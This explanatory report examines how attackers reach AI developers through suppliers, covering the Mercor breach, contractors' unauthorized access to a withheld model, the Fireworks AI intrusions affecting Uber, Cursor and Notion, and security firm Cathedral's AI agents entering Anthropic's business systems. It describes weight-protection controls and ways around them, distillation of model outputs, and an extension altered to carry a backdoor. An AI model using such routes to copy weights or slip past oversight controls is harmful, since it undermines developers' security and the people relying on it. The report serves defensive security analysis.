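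None of these later intrusions lasted as long as the one at Hewlett Packard. This may be partly because defenders have improved since then, but it is too early to conclude that such long intrusions have ended. Reuters published its detailed history of the Hewlett Packard intrusion more than nine years after the first known infections. With the same delay, an intrusion that began at a provider in 2021 would become public in 2030.

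## Data-labeling vendors, recruiting platforms and contractors of AI developers

AI developers pay outside firms to produce some of their training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic lists data-labeling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These suppliers seldom administer a developer's computers, so an intruder who breaks into one gains far less control than APT10 gained from an MSP. Such a break-in usually reveals how developers train their models and who does the work. In April 2026, though, Anthropic learned that contractors at some of its suppliers had also gained access to a model it was withholding from the public.

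### What these suppliers do and hold

A data-labeling vendor finds people to write examples for a model, grade its answers or hold test conversations with it. The work was once mostly labeling pictures, hence the name, but developers now also want the judgement of doctors, lawyers and engineers. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data, as Nolan explains in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (2026). It is also a recruiting platform, so it handles job applicants' personal details alongside its clients' projects. Scale AI, also in San Francisco, runs a platform called Outlier with 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you're working on?* (2026).

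OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses hundreds of contractors to review real users' conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how they work. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a user typed, sometimes a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user wanted, and rates and criticises several possible answers. Contractors judge the answers against instruction guides, one of which specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person.

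The dashboard leaves out usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a filter meant to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Some tasks also come with a summary of the user's earlier requests, which may include where that person lives. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

Cox worked from leaked guides, Slack channels and real prompts, so someone with access had shared the material with a journalist and could as easily have shared it with a rival developer.

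| What a supplier may hold | What an outsider could learn or do with it |
|---|---|
| Task instructions | See which skills a developer is trying to improve |
| Grading criteria | See which answers the developer rewards |
| Training examples | Train another model on them |
| User conversations | Read the private or business affairs of the developer's customers |
| Workers' identities | Choose people to impersonate, bribe or recruit |
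| Accounts in the developer's tools | Use its models, sometimes including unreleased ones |

### How their access compares with a provider's

MSP access was useful to APT10 because it was standing, it was privileged, it led from one break-in to many clients, and its misuse looked like ordinary work. Data-labeling vendors usually lack privileged access, but the access they do have often shares the other three properties.

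A contractor can normally use their account to talk to a model or grade its answers, but not to install software, create other accounts or read the developer's files. Separate controls protect the model weights. At Anthropic, two people have to approve any access to the weights, and limits on outgoing bandwidth make them harder to copy out, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of a document the company published that month. These controls are designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet stop the most sophisticated state attackers. A labeling contractor still starts much further from the weights than a supplier with technical accounts, such as an IT outsourcer.

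Contractors have standing access for as long as a project lasts. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through the platforms on which it collects human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A developer could hardly approve that many sessions one at a time, so it leaves the accounts active, much as clients did for their MSPs.

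Rival developers often share a vendor. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An intruder at an MSP had to move from the shared machines into each client's network. An intruder at a data vendor may not need to, because the clients have already sent the vendor their instructions and grading criteria. This material can be stolen from the vendor even if the developer's own security is excellent.

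Misuse by a contractor is also hard to distinguish from legitimate work, since the work consists of talking to the model. Some contractors are red-teamers, who are paid to coax harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can fix the weakness. A contractor who wanted those answers for their own use would type much the same questions.

Anthropic's automated filters against help with biological weapons were, by mistake, not running on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of anything they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. A Claude model checked every message that a person had sent and marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly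 chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Many Cloud Hopper victims had no comparable record to review. But the search was for biological content, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of misuse, such as collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

### The Mercor breach

The intruders reached Mercor in March 2026 through software it used, a free code library called LiteLLM that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had earlier tampered with Trivy, a widely used security scanner, to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The Next Web reports that the group used those credentials on 27 March to publish two altered versions of the library. The added code collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on and sent them to the attackers.

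The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM is downloaded some 97 million times a month. At an even rate, that is about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of them may have fetched older versions. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

An AI developer that hired Mercor also depended on LiteLLM's maintainers and on a scanner they used, much as clients in Cloud Hopper depended on their providers' contractors.

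Mercor said that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, that it had "moved promptly" to contain the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. It did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that had said it held Mercor's data.

Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, this consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The Next Web reports the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), published two days later, states that Mercor had not validated the claim and that the full scope was still unconfirmed. The figure is therefore best treated as the gang's claim. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate,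 because a larger theft puts more pressure on the victim.

Lapsus$ also published samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If the samples are genuine, the gang accessed at least some internal systems, but they can't show how much it took. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have passed on stolen credentials. That would explain how a 40-minute exposure led to such a large theft.

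For AI developers, the important question was whether the thieves had taken their training methods. The Next Web lists criteria for selecting data, labeling procedures and training strategies among the things the breach may have exposed, and argues that a method is harder for a competitor to reproduce than a dataset. Nearly three quarters of the claimed haul consisted of interviews and identity documents, and none of the haul's three categories was client material as such. This is only slightly reassuring, because a developer's grading criteria might fill a few dozen pages, a tiny fraction of four terabytes, and Mercor's staff could easily have discussed them in Slack messages or support tickets.

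Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, and made no public comment. OpenAI continued its current projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. By 4 April, Anthropic had said nothing publicly about its own exposure. The Next Web reported that day that Google was understood to be assessing the breach. These responses don't show what data each developer lost. Meta may have had more at stake in Mercor's files, or may have been more cautious.

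On 1 April a Hawaii resident, Lisa Gill, filed a class action against Mercor in a federal court in California. She alleges that poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud, and that attackers got in through the tampered library. The exposed data may include Social Security numbers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor soon faced several class actions over personal information. These suits may establish what happened to the workers' data, but they are less likely to reveal what happened to the developers' methods, because the people suing don't own those methods and the developers would rather keep them out of court.

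Mercor's business seems to have recovered quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was telling investors it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers, though Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach. The talks with investors were at an early stage, but they suggest that a supplier can survive admitting a breach. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and other providers in Cloud Hopper had feared the consequences of telling their clients.

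### Outsiders reach Anthropic's Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding security flaws that attackers could exploit. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

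According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member of the group that gained access to Mythos was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, and the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

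Anthropic's August 2026 report confirms part of this story. After an outside tip in April, the company found that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

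The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since both involve contractors, a supplier's systems and about two weeks in April. The Mercor connection is less certain because it rests on Bloomberg's reporting, and Anthropic's published findings, as the press and commentators describe them, don't mention a Mercor leak. If Bloomberg is right, information stolen from one supplier became useful to people with access through a supplier within four weeks of the LiteLLM attack. They would still have needed the contractor's access to get in, though that access might not have been enough without the stolen information.

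Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach the model, China had already reached it. He offered no evidence for this. He argued more convincingly that a leak was very likely because thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access.

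A contractor with this sort of key can collect a model's answers, though not its weights, and use them to train another model, which developers call distillation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers this by far the most worrying use of the contractors' access. According to rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that uses roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in the copying model. Over two weeks, that would be about 714 transcripts a day. A few people typing by hand would struggle to produce that many, but a simple script could do it in the background, so two weeks was long enough for somebody who had planned ahead. There is no public evidence that these contractors tried.

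### Three further routes through workers and vendors

An outsider can also reach an AI developer through its suppliers without breaking into anything. Most documented cases come from other industries, and much of the argument about AI developers is still inference.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor with a false identity | North Koreans have held remote jobs at American companies | Impostors have worked for AI developers' labeling vendors |
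| A recruiting platform as a source of targets | A man working for Chinese intelligence collected CVs through a false job advertisement | Spies use such platforms, or data stolen from them, to find people who train AI models |
| A vendor that also serves a rival country's laboratories | News organisations have reported American vendors' sales to Chinese laboratories | One client's training methods reach another through the vendor |

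In 2025 Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, pleaded guilty to helping North Koreans get remote IT jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers used stolen American identities, and Chapman kept their company laptops running in her home so that they appeared to be in the United States. Mandiant's long-running cases from 2025 also involved such workers. They mostly want to earn wages for their government, but their jobs give them the same access a spy would have in that position.

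Labeling work would suit an impostor, because it is remote and vendors hire in large numbers. Anthropic left the vetting of its roughly 50,000 feedback workers to the vendors, many of which had weak screening. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with hostile intentions could probably have got a job at one of them, for instance as a red-teamer. This is not evidence that an impostor was hired. An impostor would also be harder to find than APT10 was, because they would be using an account the vendor had issued to them and there would be no malware to discover.

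In 2020 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, admitted in an American court that he had worked for Chinese intelligence. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. He passed on those he thought would interest his handlers. The applicants had supplied the information themselves and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

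A platform for AI work would make this kind of search easier, because its users have already described their skills and sometimes which projects they worked on. A spy could pose as an employer and invite the right people to apply, or use a stolen user database to write to them directly, perhaps offering well-paid consulting. If the claims about the Mercor data are accurate, a buyer of the data could also use the interviews and identity documents to impersonate an expert whom a developer already trusts. All of this is inferred from the data the platforms hold.

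**Vendors with clients in rival countries.** In November 2026 ChinaTalk linked nine data vendors to work for Chinese laboratories, among them Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible. The kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. That figure is third-hand. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes it to two entrepreneurs who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

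Some of the reported sales involved reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on its performance. ChinaTalk said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but did not identify what the employee bought. The research firm SemiAnalysis believed that Surge AI had sold environments to two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these had played a major role in improving their models.

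A guide that Mercor published in September 2026 gives an idea of how much a vendor's work can improve a model. Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to further train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent, or from about 77 tasks to 131. The guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba, and Mercor could have done the work without Alibaba's involvement because anyone can download many of the Qwen models.

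A vendor that has filled many orders for one developer knows which exercises make a model better, and can design good exercises for the next client without copying any files. This is a more plausible concern than a vendor passing on another client's secrets, which contracts normally forbid and which a sale to a Chinese laboratory does not prove. ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standard datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. A developer could try to forbid reuse of the environments it paid for, but stopping a vendor's employees from applying what they had learned would be much harder.

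ChinaTalk also raised a national security concern, warning that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military as well as civilian uses. It did not establish that any of the reported sales covered those subjects, and it cautioned that training on ordinary coding tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at hacking.

### What tighter checks cost the workers

A vendor can make impersonation harder by asking for identity documents, interviewing applicants on video and monitoring workers' computer activity while they work, but each of these checks intrudes on many honest people. In October 2026 the European Centre for Digital Rights, a campaign group known as noyb, brought complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks its workers, Euronews reports. The group objects that big technology companies should not know what these people are working on. European data protection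 law generally allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Catching impostors is a legitimate purpose, so a dispute of this kind is likely to depend on how much tracking it requires.

Even a check that sounds accurate can also flag mostly honest workers when impostors are a tiny share of a large workforce. Suppose that 90 of Outlier's 900,000 workers were impostors, and that a check caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest workers. It would catch 81 impostors and flag about 9,000 honest workers. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be impostors, and the company would have to investigate the rest or stop giving them work.

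The checks also create records that someone can steal. If Lapsus$ described the stolen data accurately, most of what it took from Mercor was video interviews and identity documents, which a vendor collects partly to verify applicants' identities. The same files would help an impostor pass another vendor's checks.

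## IT outsourcers, hosting firms and testing firms of AI developers

Some suppliers need accounts or keys in an AI developer's own systems, including the firm that manages employees' laptops, the makers of its sales and payroll software, the companies whose machines run its models, and outside testers. Their access resembles an MSP's more closely than a data-labeling vendor's does. In October 2026, criminals misused such access at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, and a security firm got into Anthropic's business systems through software made by other companies.

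### The access each supplier needs

A firm that runs a developer's IT support is an MSP with administrator rights over employees' laptops and accounts. Its access can have all four properties. An intruder in such a firm could read employees' email and documents, then take over a researcher's laptop and use whatever the researcher can open. The model weights are harder to reach if the developer guards them separately, as Anthropic does by requiring two people to approve any access. But an intruder who can reset any employee's password might be able to impersonate both approvers, unless approval also depends on something the IT firm can't replace, such as a physical security key. Criminals may not need to break in, since some have talked help-desk staff into resetting passwords for them. How much of this work the leading developers outsource isn't public.

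Business software usually gets its access through a token, a credential that lets one program read or change data in another. A sales program may read employees' email to record contacts with customers, and a note-taking program may post transcripts of meetings. Tokens often keep working until somebody revokes them, and one software maker may hold tokens for thousands of clients. A thief who uses a token to read messages looks much like the program, which reads messages all day. The thief can reach business records and conversations, but not the AI developer's model weights, unless somebody has connected the program to the systems that store the weights or pasted a credential for those systems into a message.

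Hosting firms have the most direct route to a model's weights, because the weights must be loaded onto the machines that run the model. How much this matters depends on the model. Fireworks mostly runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, but its clients also adapt these models and keep their versions private. Developers of secret models often rent machines from large cloud companies but keep the administrator passwords to themselves. Even so, an intruder with deep control of the cloud company's machines might be able to read what runs on them.

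Outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before a model's release. They normally need an account that lets them query the model, and the developer can close the account when the test ends. A tester's account, like the key that contractors used to reach Mythos, would let an intruder use an unreleased model but not download its weights. The tester's files may be more valuable to an intruder, because a report on how a model's safeguards fail also shows how to get past them.

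One testing firm may hold such reports on several developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one supplier, Irregular, that reportedly worked with all three. Few firms have both the skills for this work and the developers' trust, so it is hard for developers to avoid sharing some of them.

The table applies the four properties of MSP access to typical arrangements. Individual contracts differ.

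| Supplier | Is access standing? | Is it privileged? | Can one break-in affect many clients? | Is misuse hard to spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT support | Yes | Yes | Yes, if clients share its systems or staff | Yes |
| Business software | Usually | Depends on the permissions granted | Yes | Yes |
| Model hosting | Yes | Yes, on the machines it manages | Yes | Partly, since copying large weight files creates unusual traffic |
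| Outside testing | For the length of a test | Rarely | Yes, through stored reports and keys | Yes, since testers try harmful requests themselves |

### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Fireworks, founded in 2022 and based in San Mateo, California, has more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes the company's bulletin of 9 November, which describes two break-ins. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, sets the bulletins beside the notices from three affected clients: Uber, the ride-hailing company; Cursor, which makes an AI coding program; and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. The main events were these:

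- 6 October: Fireworks discovers that someone is misusing its internal credentials and begins to contain the intrusion.
- 7 October: An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data.
- 9 October: Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections with the company.
- 23 October: A cloud provider that hosts Fireworks's research machines has a security incident.
- 24 October: An intruder goes through that provider to Fireworks's development machines and runs an unauthorised program there.
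- 29 October: An altered version of Anthropic's coding tool appears in Cursor's online marketplace.
- 2 November: Fireworks tells Notion that intruders have accessed a small set of its data.
- 10 November: Uber files notices with state attorneys general.

In the first break-in, the intruder used Fireworks's internal credentials to read some clients' keys and tokens for other services. The clients had stored these with Fireworks for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got its internal credentials, so the intrusion may have begun well before 6 October.

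Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed clients' models or datasets. By 9 November it had found that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. The first bulletin may still have been accurate when Fireworks published it. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, dates the first bulletin to 9 October, two weeks before a second break-in that exposed more client data. Fireworks detected the second break-in on the day it happened.

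Fireworks AI says it found no impact on its main service for running models and that it does not store payment card numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

### What Uber, Cursor and Notion lost

The three clients had arranged their data differently, so the intruders got different things from each. All three attribute their losses to Fireworks, but as David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all.

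Hackers stole **Uber** drivers' personal information and driver's licence details. State notices list about 7,870 affected people in three states, but Uber has not given a total. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*, Uber says it has found no misuse of the data so far and is offering the drivers free credit monitoring.

Sources differ on where the intruder found the data. Bureau of AI places it in Uber's account with Fireworks, while David places it in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. David's version is more likely, because Uber says its own alerts never went off, and it would normally have alerts only on systems it could monitor.

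The alerts probably did not go off because the intruder did only what Fireworks was allowed to do. The credentials were valid, belonged to the supplier that Uber had built the environment for, and gave permission to read the data in it. An alert for failed logins or unknown accounts would have had nothing to detect. Uber would have needed an alert for something like a connection from an unfamiliar address or a large download when Fireworks had no work to do. Even those alerts might have failed if the intruder was working from inside Fireworks's network or if Fireworks regularly read the whole store. The support account at the Australian construction company had caused the same difficulty ten years earlier.

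The dates also show that the intruder read Uber's data after Fireworks had discovered a problem but before it told Uber. If Fireworks had warned every client on 6 October, Uber might have cut the connection in time. But Fireworks may not have known yet that Uber was at risk, and providers in Cloud Hopper had probably faced the same problem. The three-day delay was short by the standards of that campaign, but the intruder needed only one day to read Uber's data.

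**Cursor** suffered a longer chain of intrusions, which began with an access key it had issued to Fireworks, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) explains that the key opened a store of records from past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. This access looked modest because it was read-only, but some records contained API credentials that nobody had removed. The intruder used them to enter more of Cursor's systems and steal information from several software services.

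The intruder used one of the stolen credentials to put altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on the server that supplies Cursor's marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October and exposed up to 5,000 developers. They carried malicious code under Anthropic's name, although nobody had broken into Anthropic.

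The altered extension tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the developer's computer. According to the Japanese version of Cursor's notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the code contained an error, and the backdoor apparently worked only in the very rare cases where someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. Without that error, the intruder could have gone from Fireworks through Cursor to thousands of programmers' machines, and perhaps on to their employers.

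Cursor says the intruder saw session records from fewer than 0.05 per cent of its users and compromised API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01 per cent of its customers. The intruder needed only a few working credentials. Unlike most of the Cloud Hopper providers, Cursor was open about its part in the incident, which it said involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

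Intruders at Fireworks accessed transcripts of conversations between **Notion**'s users and its AI assistant. Notion had sent the transcripts to Fireworks to be sorted by subject, for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that on 2 November the exposed data appeared to be artificial test data. Notion still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had accessed.

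Notion took sensible precautions, but too late to protect the transcripts. The company received its first warning 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first break-in and nine days after the second, and it isn't clear which break-in exposed its data. The exposure affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces, the separate areas where Notion's customers keep their documents. Most of the transcripts weren't labelled with their author or workspace, but users may have typed names or passwords into the conversations. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its assistant.

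Only Cursor's case follows the whole pattern of Cloud Hopper, in which intruders go from the supplier into the client's own network. It also shows that an account can be dangerous without administrator rights. APT10 looked for powerful accounts from the start, while the key Cursor had given Fireworks allowed very little until the intruder used it to open files and found better credentials in them.

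### How far the Fireworks case applies to AI developers

Uber and Notion use AI models but don't train leading ones. Cursor is harder to classify because CyberSec24 reports that it used Fireworks to train models as well as run them, and the Japanese notice lists Grok, a family of large AI models, among the company's own products that the attack did not affect. The Fireworks case is the closest recent parallel to Cloud Hopper at an AI supplier, but no public evidence shows that the attack exposed the weights of a leading model.

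Fireworks blames a criminal group that wants to sell access to other people's AI models, though outsiders can't easily check that attribution. In this kind of theft, known as LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run up charges on a victim's account and resell access to the models. Greig quotes Mandiant and Google, which have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access.

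If Fireworks is right, the thieves' motive probably made them easier to catch, because someone is eventually billed for stolen computing. A spy with the same credentials could copy a dataset or a private model and barely change the account's bill. The spy would also have less reason to put malicious code in front of 5,000 programmers, one of whom might notice it. The Fireworks intrusions became public quickly, but this is weak evidence that developers would discover an espionage campaign as quickly.

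### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Cathedral is a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies. Its founders include former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In October 2026, Cathedral told Anthropic that its own AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for security flaws for a reward if they follow its rules.

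Most of what is public comes from a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post reviewed, and from Anthropic's statements in reply. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises both. According to the draft, the agents found a way in after running for less than 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both can be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the outside products. The 12 hours would then understate the total effort, but the sequence would suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than the products it had bought.

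| Data or system | Did Cathedral reach it? |
|---|---|
| Salaries and job offers | Yes |
| Meeting transcripts | Yes |
| Slack messages, including some about advanced AI models | Yes |
| Business contacts and basic user account records | Yes, some of them |
| Customers' messages to Claude and its replies | No, according to Anthropic |
| Source code for its AI systems | No, according to Anthropic |
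| Model weights | No, according to Anthropic |

An intelligence service could use pay records to choose which employees to approach with a bribe or a job offer, and messages among researchers to learn which methods work and which have failed.

Anthropic says it noticed some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian account, quotes the company as having detected "part" of the activity, so the rest presumably went unnoticed until the report. The intruders at Hewlett Packard, by contrast, stayed for years. But Cathedral told Anthropic what it had found, and says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. A spy would not have reported the findings or limited the access, and might have used the first day to prepare another way back in. Nobody has shown how far such an intruder could have gone from Anthropic's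 business systems.

Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the makers confirmed that they had fixed it.

The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were. In its draft, Cathedral argued that ordinary business software could endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations, and called this a warning to American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. The confirmed facts support a more limited conclusion than Cathedral's, that flaws in bought software exposed confidential records and conversations at a leading AI developer. There is no evidence that they exposed its models.

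Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses the startup of not fully following the programme's rules and of not honestly disclosing everything it had done in the systems. Cathedral says it followed good practice for security research. Outsiders would need to compare Anthropic's logs with Cathedral's full report to settle this. Both companies had business reasons to present the incident favourably, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to go public, according to *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026).

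Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he also said that connecting such software is a huge problem for everyone. Cognition competes with Anthropic in coding tools, but his criticism is moderate and fits what Anthropic confirmed.

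### Whether a state has reached model weights through a supplier

No state intruder is publicly known to have reached an AI developer's model weights through a supplier. The closest documented event is the Fireworks intrusion, in which a group that the company considers criminal reached incomplete weights belonging to a few clients. "Incomplete" could mean that the group had only some of a model's files, which might be useless on their own, or a version saved partway through training, which it could probably run. Fireworks has not named the clients or described the models.

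State-linked groups have shown they can get into suppliers, as APT10 did in Cloud Hopper and Storm-0940 did through ConnectWise's backup program. To steal an AI developer's weights, they would still have to find a supplier with a route to them, get past the developer's separate controls and copy very large files without being stopped. These obstacles may explain why there is no public case of such a theft. A theft may also have happened without anyone finding or disclosing it, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and the models working as before.

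A state might not have to carry out the first break-in itself. Google's researchers have described criminal groups that specialise in breaking in and then hand over to others, who resell the use of AI models. An intelligence service could pose as a buyer. There is no public evidence that this happened with the access stolen from Fireworks.

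## Why access gained before a model is valuable can still matter later

An intruder who breaks into a young AI developer's supplier may find little worth taking. The break-in can still pay off if the access lasts until the developer has trained a model that a foreign government or a competitor wants. The argument has four steps:

1. AI developers take on suppliers while they are small and lightly defended.
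2. Suppliers' access tends to last, and to widen.
3. A foothold costs an intruder little to keep.
4. The things it may reach become more valuable.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several early supplier relationships are public, but almost nothing is known about how developers manage their suppliers' accounts. Cloud Hopper supports only part of the argument, because APT10's victims were already valuable when the group entered their networks.

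### Early suppliers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was using Scale AI by September 2019, more than three years before it released ChatGPT. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers sent Scale written instructions and about 100 examples of their own, followed by a stream of short texts, each with four possible continuations. Scale's workers picked the best continuation for each text, and Scale sent their choices back to OpenAI, which used them to train GPT-2, an early language model. Scale AI (2019) wrote about the project on its blog that November.

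Scale was still supplying OpenAI years later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper, mentions a team of about 40 contractors hired through Scale and the freelance site Upwork. In June 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Metz (2025) in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. The public dates span nearly six years, but they don't prove that the work was continuous or that any one account stayed open that long.

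Surge AI also began working with AI developers early. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI hired freelancers to write the first thousand school maths problems for a new dataset, then brought in Surge to expand it to 8,500. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors, says Surge won Anthropic as a client in 2022, about a year after Anthropic was founded, and has since held contracts with almost every leading developer.

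An intruder at these suppliers would have gained little at the time. In the 2019 project, Scale received texts and returned its workers' choices, which didn't require an account on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI also published the project's code and some of those choices, and later the full set of maths problems, so most of what an intruder could have stolen soon became public. By 2022 the connection was somewhat closer, since the researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

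It is harder to show that the developers were lightly defended. Small companies usually have few security staff, but no public account shows how well OpenAI or Anthropic controlled suppliers' accounts in those years. Anthropic has acknowledged that many of its labeling vendors still screened workers poorly in early 2026, which suggests controls on suppliers can lag well behind a developer's growth.

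### Accounts that outlast the work

Nobody has published an audit of suppliers' login accounts at an AI developer. The best figures come from US government agencies, whose inspectors check whether people lose their access when they leave.

In April 2023, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, listed 18,454 contractor employees as active. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), a report by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA), found that 1,821 of them, or 10 per cent, no longer worked on any current contract. Only 15 of the 1,821 still had permission to use the network that October, but 12 of those could reach systems with sensitive data such as tax records. When the auditors rechecked 13 of the 15 in February 2024, two still had access.

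The 10 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects bad record-keeping. The auditors could not check 299 of the 1,821 people, and about 1 per cent of the rest had working network access. That is reassuring about a typical former contractor, but much less so about the agency as a whole, because an intruder may need only one working account.

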